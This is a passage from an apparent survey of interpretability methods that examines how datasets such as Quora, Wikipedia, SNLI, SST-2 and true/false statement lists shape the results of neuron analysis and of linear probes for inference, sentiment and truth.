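Local clusters can produce the illusion when datasets occupy different regions of the space. Suppose the Quora questions lie in one region and the Wikipedia sentences in another, each with its own clusters by topic. The Quora sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from the same cluster, perhaps questions about songs. The furthest Wikipedia sentences come from an unrelated cluster, perhaps wartime dates. Both sets of ten look coherent, although the direction may represent neither songs nor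 dates.

Sentences from the four sources occupied different regions of activation space, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's source from its activation with high accuracy. As the account predicts, the sentences with the highest activations along a direction resembled their nearest neighbours more when the direction had a pattern than when it didn't, but the similarity scores were low in both cases (0.026 and 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1).

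Pooling the sources wouldn't necessarily help. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten values in two sources, the ranges overlapped 38% of the time, and in those cases there was no clear reason to treat either source as showing the neuron's "real" meaning. In the other cases, a pooled top ten would come entirely from one source, so the researcher would never see the meaning suggested by the other.

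### Is the dataset to blame, or the top ten?

The method may have been at fault as well as the data. A neuron's top ten Quora questions are 0.006% of the 164,246 in the set, so a description based on them could be wrong about all the rest. Unusual sentences are also overrepresented in these lists. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. However, removing the outliers did not remove the illusion.

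Another experiment in the paper partly tests this reply, because it used all the sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each source's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's value, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. By chance, such a trend should appear for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs. The trend appeared for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single source, but for only 1.9% in all four sources.

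Looking beyond the top ten didn't remove the dependence on the dataset, since most trends that held in one source failed in at least one other. But it did reveal some directions that were probably global. In about five out of six of the pairs with a trend in all four sources, the word's frequency rose in all four or fell in all four. If the trends were unrelated, that would happen in only one case out of eight. Many of these words were common, such as "can", "are" and "she". They are less striking than song meanings but more likely to reflect something about the model.

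The same problem arises with images, even for methods that don't use top activations. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, examined methods that explain an image classifier using a second, labelled set of images. Changing that second set changed the explanation of the same classifier. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing images similar to the classifier's training data. That advice is harder to follow for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, because any convenient test set covers only a small part of its training data.

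### The return to neurons in 2026

Results like these helped turn researchers away from studying single neurons, but several have recently argued for going back. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. On this view, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one idea and expanded from it. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

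By "neurons", Cammarata means values inside a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates of the activation itself. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, which computes thousands of intermediate values and passes each one separately through a nonlinear function. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) explains that this separate nonlinear step gives MLP neurons a special status, and that activation coordinates have no such step. That fits the finding that BERT's coordinates looked no more meaningful than random directions. Still, the coordinates aren't wholly arbitrary, since similar patterns recur along them in independently trained models.

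The newer work could therefore be right about MLP neurons without contradicting the BERT result, but it still needs to be tested on varied text. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits. Cammarata's long note on it covers how to treat weak activations and what counts as one job, but not which texts the audits used.

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested written descriptions of neurons in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The abstract gives the size of a comparison corpus, 10 billion tokens, but not its contents. That is hundreds of times more text than the BERT study had, and a broad mixture would protect against the illusion much better than Quora alone. Size alone gives less protection. The description "Questions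 about the meaning of songs" would probably have passed a similar test for neuron 221 if all the test sentences had come from Quora.

In a more convincing test from the same study, new text written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in the corpus. This shows that the descriptions apply beyond the sentences already collected, but they may not cover everything a neuron does.

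In a 2026 reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters asked which prompts and documents the results rest on and proposed harder ones: patterns the model must learn within the prompt, gibberish, system prompts, and attempts to get round safety training. Researchers most want to explain unexpected behaviour, which may be rare in ordinary text.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, avoids part of the problem by looking at what a neuron does to the output as well as what activates it. The paper lists the BERT result among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons. It reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. That measure would rarely catch a neuron that responded to songs on Quora and dates on Wikipedia, because the two would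 rarely appear in the same sentence. An example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct addresses the objection more directly. One neuron promotes the name "John" both when the prompt is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels and when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, so it makes the same contribution for two inputs that look unrelated.

Relying on one model can mislead much as relying on one dataset can. Tigges and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons they examined raised their model's prediction error by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Whether the larger models count as cleaner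 depends on whether an explanation has to cover a share of the neurons or every neuron in use.

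## What do probes trained on SNLI and SST-2 pick up?

A classifier can label about two thirds of SNLI examples correctly after reading only the hypothesis, the second sentence in each pair, so a probe can score well without picking up how the two sentences relate. SST-2 has fewer problems of this kind. Sentiment directions work well across several kinds of review, although they affect a model's output less on real reviews than on simple templates.

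### How workers wrote SNLI

SNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is false, and "neutral" if it could be either.

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) took nearly all the premises from an existing collection of photo captions. About 2,500 paid online workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as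 a possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

SNLI's labels are reliable. Four more workers labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, and the majority label matched the original writer's 91% of the time. The problem is the habits workers developed while writing hundreds of thousands of sentences on request.

### What the hypothesis gives away

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to predict SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone. It used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, but got 67% of the test labels right. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%, and a word-based classifier that Bowman and colleagues trained on both the premise and the hypothesis scored 78%.

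On MultiNLI, SNLI's more varied successor, the same method scored 52% to 54%, against 35% for the commonest label.

Some of the words that give the label away are easy to explain.

| Label | Giveaway words in SNLI | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, "at least" | Replacing a detail with something more general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, favourite, first | Adding a plausible detail |
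| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Denying the premise, or swapping in something incompatible |

"Cat" is on the list because so many photos show dogs. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits, since their example caption contains both "animals" and "outdoors". Length is also a cue. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

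They then split the test set into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93% on the easy pairs and 73% on the hard ones. That model had clearly learned something beyond the cues, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated how much.

These cues don't make any individual label wrong. A dog is an animal, and a model has to capture that. The cues are a problem because they are spread so unevenly across the three labels. Deleting the easy examples doesn't fix this, because if we removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would then indicate one of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across labels instead.

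### A shortcut that needs both sentences

A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect every shortcut, because some involve the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A model could therefore do well by treating word overlap as a sign of entailment.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to catch models that do this. It has 30,000 pairs, which they generated from templates to test three rules:

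- A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This rule wrongly predicts that "The judge called the lawyer" entails "The lawyer called the judge".
- A premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The senator near the lawyer danced" would then entail "The lawyer danced".
- A premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it. "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" would then entail "The actor slept".

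Each rule gives the right answer for half of its pairs. McCoy and colleagues trained four models, including BERT, on MultiNLI. All four scored almost perfectly on the pairs where the rule works. On the other half, where guessing would score 50%, they mostly scored below 10%.

BERT misclassified every pair with a swapped subject and object. It could probably tell subjects from objects, since earlier work had found that the same version of BERT did well on grammatical tests that require the distinction. But MultiNLI rarely required it to use that ability. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit the first rule and only 261 that break it. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data made the failures less severe.

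### Do the cues work on harder data?

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, changed how workers write hypotheses by having them try to fool a trained model. When the model got the label wrong, other people checked the worker's label. The process ran for three rounds, with a stronger model each time, and the test sets included only hypotheses that had fooled the model and been checked.

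The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. "All data" means SNLI, MultiNLI, a fact-checking dataset and Adversarial NLI itself. Random guessing would score about 33% throughout.

| Test set | Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | Hypothesis only, trained on all data | Both sentences, trained on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 71.8% | 71.4% | 92.6% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 33.1% | 49.7% | 73.8% |
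| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 29.4% | 46.3% | 48.9% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 32.2% | 42.8% | 44.4% |

The cues from SNLI and MultiNLI don't help on Adversarial NLI. This is partly by design, because the model would probably label correctly any hypothesis that those cues could solve, and such examples rarely entered the test set. But the second column shows that Adversarial NLI has cues of its own. In the last two rounds, seeing the premise improved RoBERTa's score by less than three points, so a modest score there isn't evidence of inference either.

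### What would an "entailment direction" contain?

These studies trained whole classifiers rather than probes, but the same cues are a problem for a probe if the activations encode them. A language model's activations very likely encode whether a sentence contains "nobody".

For difference of means, we can work out the effect. Suppose a negation word in the hypothesis adds some vector n to the activation, whatever the label. If a share p of contradictions and a share q of entailments contain a negation word, then the average contradiction minus the average entailment includes the term

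(p − q) n

on top of anything that represents contradiction itself. Every other cue adds a similar term. Most single words add little, since each of the five strongest contradiction words appears in at most 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. Broader properties such as length and vagueness vary across many more sentences and could add more. The direction would then be a blend of inference, negation, vagueness and length, and SNLI's own test set couldn't separate them.

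A probe's accuracy on SNLI should be compared with a hypothesis-only baseline as well as with chance. A three-way probe with 75% accuracy is 42 points above chance but only 3 to 8 points above classifiers given only the hypothesis. A direction trained on SNLI that also classified both the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS accurately would be much better evidence that the model represents entailment.

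### Properties the model didn't need

Researchers have also probed inference models for simpler properties, such as tense, hoping to learn what the models rely on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probing can show this. They selected about 70,000 MultiNLI training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Since tense never varies in these pairs, it can't help a model choose between the labels. They trained some models on these pairs and others on an equally large sample of ordinary MultiNLI pairs, then probed all of them for tense using a separate set of sentences.

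Probe accuracy was between 78% and 83% in every case. For each type of model, it differed by at most two points between cases where tense could matter and cases where it couldn't. Results were similar when the probes tested whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Again, it made little difference whether tense could help with the task.

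They also tried an artificial task in which the label for a string of letters depended only on its first letter. Even when they inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, a probe detected it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller models encoded less of this irrelevant information.

The models in this study were much smaller and simpler than current language models, and the probes were small neural networks, not linear classifiers. But the problem is, if anything, worse for language models. Representing tense, negation and sentiment helps a language model predict text in general, so finding any of these in its activations for SNLI sentences is no evidence that it uses them to judge entailment.

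### SST-2 and the missing neutral reviews

The text in SST-2 comes from the film review website Rotten Tomatoes. An earlier project had collected 10,662 short excerpts, half from positive reviews and half from negative ones. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which breaks these excerpts into 215,154 phrases, from single words to full sentences. Three workers rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive.

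The workers who labeled SST saw each phrase without the review it came from. They rated many full sentences neutral even though the critic had a clear opinion, and they rated most of the short phrases neutral too.

Researchers make SST-2, the two-class version of the treebank, by dropping the neutral items and merging the strong and mild ratings into one positive and one negative class. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017), for example, put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and removed sentences between 0.4 and 0.6. The usual split, as given in *Assessing State-of-the-Art Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art Sentiment Datasets* (2017), has 9,613 sentences, about 19% fewer than the treebank's 11,855. Dropping neutral items removes a much larger share of the phrases. In *Cell-aware Stacked LSTMs for Modeling Sentences* (2018), the number of training items falls from 318,582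 to 98,794, counting repeated phrases.

SST-2 leaves out neutral items, which makes the labels cleaner but also makes the task easier than judging sentiment in ordinary text, most of which expresses none. A probe trained on SST-2 never learns how to classify a neutral sentence like "The film opens on Friday", and its test score doesn't measure whether it can.

### How far does a list of words get?

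Words such as "awful" and "wonderful" predict SST-2's labels, but they are not a confound in the way that "nobody" is in SNLI. "Awful" itself expresses a negative opinion, while whether a sentence containing "nobody" is a contradiction depends on the premise. A probe that responds to sentiment words therefore detects part of what sentiment is, but it is unclear whether it detects anything more.

In 2013, most sentiment classifiers ignored word order, and Socher and colleagues noted that accuracy on single sentences had not passed 80% for several years. Their model, which combined words according to grammar, reached 85.4%. So a trained word-based classifier could reach roughly 80% at the time.

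A fixed list of sentiment words probably does worse. *SentiWords* (2015) checked several such lists against the treebank and found that two of them recognised no sentiment word in about 40% of the sentences. If a list like that got every other sentence right and guessed on these, it would score 80%, and real lists make mistakes. (The 40% includes neutral sentences, so coverage of SST-2 is probably somewhat better.)

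By this standard, a probe that scores 90% on SST-2 does something that word counts can't, but only on a minority of sentences. Sentences with negation are one place to look for the difference.

### A sentiment direction from a template

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed case for a sentiment direction. They trained it on film reviews built from a template rather than on SST-2. In each review, the reviewer describes a film with an adjective, adds a verb such as "enjoyed" or "hated", and starts a conclusion for the model to complete. The adjective and verb are either both positive or both negative.

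"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" used five methods, including logistic regression and difference of means, to find a sentiment direction in the activations of adjectives. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions were similar, with cosines between 0.73 and 0.99. Their cosines with a random direction were at most 0.02.

The direction responded to more than individual words, whereas a word list would give a word the same score in every sentence. In 27 sentences with negations, such as "Don't doubt it", the measured sentiment of the negated word switched between positive and negative from the first layer to the tenth in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method.

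To test whether models use the direction, Tigges and colleagues ran a model on a positive review and a negative one. They copied the activation's position along the direction from one run into the other, left everything else unchanged, and checked whether the model's classification flipped. They did this first on the template reviews, using words left out of training, and then on 460 pairs of treebank phrases that the model, Pythia-1.4B, already classified correctly. The table reports the best layer for each method.

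| How they found the direction | Verdicts flipped, template reviews | Verdicts flipped, treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the direction that most changes the output | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Clustering into two groups | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Main axis of variation | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

The effect on the treebank is real, since random directions do almost nothing. But for the two standard probing methods it is only about a fifth as large as on the templates. Real phrases may spread their sentiment over several words, and the paired phrases didn't line up word for word as the templates did, so any direction would probably have done worse there. But part of the loss must come from the directions themselves, because the search method used the same templates and flipped three times as many verdicts.

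Tigges and colleagues point out that the search method can fit peculiarities of the training data because it optimises the effect on the output. When they used two or three dimensions instead of one, the method flipped fewer treebank verdicts, 49% and 39% respectively.

### Sentiment at the commas

Tigges and colleagues also found that models store sentiment at words and punctuation marks that have no sentiment of their own. They selected treebank reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so its starting accuracy was 100%. They then removed the sentiment direction, found with the search method, from the activations.

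Removing the direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Removing the direction only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the full effect. Replacing the commas' entire activations with the average comma activation lowered it to 81%. So almost everything at the commas that affected the classification lay along this one direction, which is strong evidence for a linear representation on this dataset.

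In another template, two characters love or hate parties and the model has to predict how one of them will feel about a gala. Changing the activations at the commas after "loves parties" or "hates parties" had about as much effect as changing those at the words before them. The summaries also mattered more over longer distances. Changing the full stops after these phrases had 29% of the effect of changing the phrases when there was no filler text, and 115% when 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each phrase.

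A probe's result may therefore depend on which token the researcher reads. So it makes sense that Marks and Tegmark used the final full stop for their truth probes, whereas averaging over a whole review mixes the summaries with everything else.

### Does a sentiment direction work on other reviews?

*The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent transfer test. It compares single directions with conceptors, which are filters that keep several directions at different strengths. The sentiment test used 1,400 sentences from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp reviews, with training on two sites and testing on the third, for each site in turn.

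The political data are tweets for or against five topics, such as feminism and climate change. The depression data are 196 short sentences that the researchers wrote about 14 symptoms. They held out one topic or symptom at a time, and the table gives the average accuracy on the held-out groups. Each result uses a single direction, the difference between the class means adjusted for the variation within each class. Guessing scores 50%.

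| Model | Sentiment, new review site | Political stance, new topic | Depression, new symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.6% | 58.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.0% | 64.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 87.1% | 57.5% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.7% | 64.8% | 97.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 93.2% | 61.1% | 97.4% |

A sentiment direction therefore transfers well from film and restaurant reviews to product reviews, and this holds in five models from four developers. But all three sources are customer reviews, and words such as "great" and "worst" mean much the same in each. The fairest comparison would be a word-based classifier trained on the same film and restaurant reviews.

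The political results show that such transfer doesn't always happen, but the labels may be part of the reason. One tweet labelled as in favour on climate change only reports deaths in a heatwave. The depression scores are probably near-perfect partly because the researchers wrote short, closely matched pairs.

The study also compared positive sentences with different alternatives, which SST-2 doesn't allow because it has no neutral class. The researchers computed the mean difference between positive sentences and each alternative on some topics, then measured what share of the difference on new topics (in squared length) lay along that direction. When the alternative was a negative sentence, the share was between 19% and 41%. When it was a statement of indifference, such as "I had no strong feelings about the film", the share was 76% to 93% in four of the models and 17% in OLMo. The low shares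 partly reflect noise, since each new topic supplied only one pair of sentences. The high shares may reflect stock phrasing, since "no strong feelings about" fits any topic. Either way, the apparent stability of the "sentiment direction" depends on what the researcher contrasts with positive text.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses another check that doesn't rely on reviews alone. It compares a direction trained on labelled sentiment data with one built from positive and negative emotions, without sentiment labels. Like a probe, this check can't show that the model uses the information.

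The newer evidence that models use the sentiment information probes find is weaker than the transfer scores. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues steered the same five models to strengthen the sentiment already present in a review, and another language model compared the results with unsteered text. Adding a difference-of-means vector made positive text more positive in 16% of cases and negative text more negative in 13%, with ties counted as failures. The figures were 56% and 47% for conceptors, and 84% and 78% for asking for stronger sentiment in the prompt.

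## How was a truth direction found in lists of true and false statements?

A probe can detect a review's sentiment from words like "awful", but no particular words make a sentence true. Telling which of "Bhopal is in India" and "Bhopal is in Peru" is true requires knowing geography. So when a truth probe works on new topics, its success is harder to attribute to particular words than a sentiment probe's. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers built such probes, found that many failed when "not" was inserted into the statements, and worked out much of the reason.

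### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to recover the knowledge inside a model even when its output is false or people can't check the answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true, so it needs no true or false labels.

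For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one version ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". They ran both through the model and recorded the last token's activation for each. The two activations differ in an uninteresting way, because the endings are different words. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. A linear probe then gave each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimised the average over all pairs of

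loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The term on the left penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the loss includes another term that is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 when p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 when both are 0.5.

This loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test set and kept the better one, so accuracy could never fall below 50%.

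The ten datasets used to test CCS were language tasks, not lists of facts. Two were collections of reviews (IMDB and Amazon), and the others covered news and encyclopedia topics, inference between sentences, story completion, reading comprehension and common sense. "True" meant the correct answer to a task, such as "positive" for a favourable review. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

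The directions also transferred to other datasets. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on them, slightly above the average for training and testing on the same dataset. Most of the accuracy seems to come from writing the text in pairs, rather than from the logical rule. When Burns and colleagues ignored the rule and took the main axis along which the paired activations differed, average accuracy was still 70.1%.

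### Leaving one topic out

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, April 2023) introduced the lists of plain factual statements that later papers reused. For five topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies), Azaria and Mitchell turned rows of a reference table into sentences. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing the 1 with another element's number makes it false. For a sixth topic, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote true statements and their opposites, and two people checked them. The six lists contain 6,084 sentences in total.

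Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each topic had been the test topic. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, and 83% for Llama-2-7B. For Llama-2-7B, accuracy ranged from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. These figures come from the layer that did best on the test topics, so they slightly overstate the classifier's accuracy.

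They also trained the same kind of classifier on BERT's representations of the sentences, and it averaged only 54% accuracy. BERT encodes wording well but encodes fewer facts than the larger models, so the low score is some evidence that wording alone couldn't explain the result.

The classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe, so its success didn't establish that there was a truth direction. It did worse on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7B, with accuracy between 56% and 64% depending on the layer. It was better at ranking true sentences above false ones than those accuracies suggest, with an AUROC of up to 0.76. The threshold was part of the problem, since the classifier labelled about 70% of these sentences true when just under half were.

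The lists consisted almost entirely of affirmative sentences. Azaria and Mitchell's paper shows the classifier's scores for two negated sentences, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, and the classifier correctly gave them low scores, but a classifier that gave every negated sentence a low score would have done just as well.

### The negation failure

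Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this two months later in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They repeated Azaria and Mitchell's procedure on LLaMA-30B with an extra list of 10,000 statements about capitals. They then negated some of the statements about science and companies, changing "The earth orbits the sun", for example, to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers.

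| Topic tested | Affirmative statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

When the training data had no negations, the probes did worse than guessing in five of the six cases. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann trained on every affirmative list, including the original versions of the test sentences, and on the negated sentences from the other topic. Accuracy rose only slightly above chance. They concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training lists but not in sentences that differed even slightly.

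CCS, with plain statements and their negations as contrast pairs, did no better. Its probes achieved a low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At two of the three layers, they had learned only which sentence contained the negation. At the last layer, the average probability was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, which satisfies both terms of the loss almost perfectly.

Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, and it does make a strictly linear probe's average score equal in both groups. But the probes behind these figures had a hidden layer, so they could use differences between the groups other than their averages. Levinstein and Herrmann say the other set-ups they tried gave similar results.

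They also objected that researchers can only label sentences they know to be true or false, which restricts them to clear and well-known facts. On such facts, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by scientists". A probe could detect any of these instead of truth and score equally well, even if the dataset included more negations.

### Cities, translations and numbers

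Marks and Tegmark responded in October 2023 with simpler statements that they could vary in controlled ways.

| Set | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine (true) | 1,496 |
| Spanish–English translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor" (false) | 354 |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four (false) | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | The same comparisons with "smaller" | 1,980 |
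| Negated cities and translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe" (true) | 1,496 and 354 |
| Likely | Text with no factual claim to judge, ending in a probable or improbable token | 10,000 |

Marks and Tegmark took some care to avoid words that would give away whether a statement was true. For false statements about cities, they drew the wrong country in proportion to how often it appeared in true statements, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than one ending in another country's name.

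The "likely" set controlled for the probability of the text, since true statements are often more probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark built it by having LLaMA-13B generate passages of up to 100 tokens and end each with either the most probable token or the 100th most probable.

To decide which activations to probe, they compared two prompts that asked the model to judge a statement. The true statement placed Toronto in Canada, and the false one placed Chicago there. They copied activations from the true prompt into the false one, one token and layer at a time. Besides the activations at the city name and at the point where the model gives its answer, those at the statement's last word and full stop affected the answer most. The model seems to summarise a clause where it ends, as with sentiment at the commas.

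Plots of these activations already suggested there might be more than one truth direction. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in LLaMA-2-70B they separated in the same direction. For cities and negated cities in the 13B model, the directions were opposed in early layers, at right angles in later ones and eventually aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association", such as the one between Beijing and China, which holds whether or not the sentence contains "not".

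### From numbers to Spanish

In the most striking transfer result, probes trained on both sets of number comparisons scored above 95% on Spanish translations in the 13B and 70B models. This held whether Marks and Tegmark used logistic regression, difference of means or CCS. The two kinds of statement share almost no words, so neither vocabulary nor topic can explain the result.

Probability might explain some of the probes' accuracy, but not all of it. In the translation set, it tracks truth so closely (the correlation of 0.95 mentioned earlier) that the "likely" probes also did well. But they fell below chance on datasets where the correlation is negative, such as negated translations and negated cities (−0.63). Probes trained on number comparisons or on cities with their negations had much better average accuracy, so they must have used something besides probability.

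### Making the model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They showed the model two translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one to judge. They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the new statement if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. They scaled the direction so that adding it would turn the average false training statement into the average true one.

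They measured the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE", and reported how much of the distance to the opposite verdict the change covered:

effect = (gap after the change − original gap) / (usual gap for the opposite class − original gap)

Suppose the average gap is −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones. If adding the direction raises the gap for false statements to +0.42, the effect is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. Each cell below gives the effect of making false statements look true, then of making true ones look false.

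| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

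Difference of means usually had the larger effect, sometimes much larger, although the methods classified translations about equally well. The directions found from statements about cities and their negations came close to reversing whether the model labeled a statement true or false, which is good evidence that the model uses something along those directions.

The "likely" row makes it harder to say what that something is. In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction from text without factual labels had a larger effect than the one from number comparisons, even though the number-comparison direction classified translations with over 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark call this baseline surprisingly good and suggest the 0.95 correlation as a possible reason. They ran the intervention only on affirmative translations, where pushing towards "probable" and pushing towards "true" should have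 much the same effect. Repeating it on negated translations would separate the two.

### Unsupervised search and the word "banana"

In December 2023, a team at Google showed that CCS has a more basic problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve a perfect loss. The proof takes one line. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then the loss is

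[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

The property could be whether the question has an even number of letters. This doesn't prove that a linear probe could find such a solution in real activations, so they ran experiments to see whether it would.

Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews from IMDB and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. On ordinary prompts, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods recovered the sentiment of the reviews. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The two simpler methods separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", and so did many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting weights.

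A more realistic version inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when her opinion was repeated several times. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may be detecting whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match, rather than Alice's opinion itself.

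Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the sentiment information was still there. The search failed because it settled on whichever difference was most prominent. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, the wording of the two endings, and relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. Whether that holds depends on the dataset and the prompt.

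The banana result also implies that the activations contain a feature for the combination of the word and the label, one that flips when either changes. A linear probe needs this feature because "banana" appears in both members of a pair, and a feature that marks only the word can't make p⁺ high and p⁻ low. A feature of the same kind turned out to explain the trouble with negation.

### Two directions instead of one

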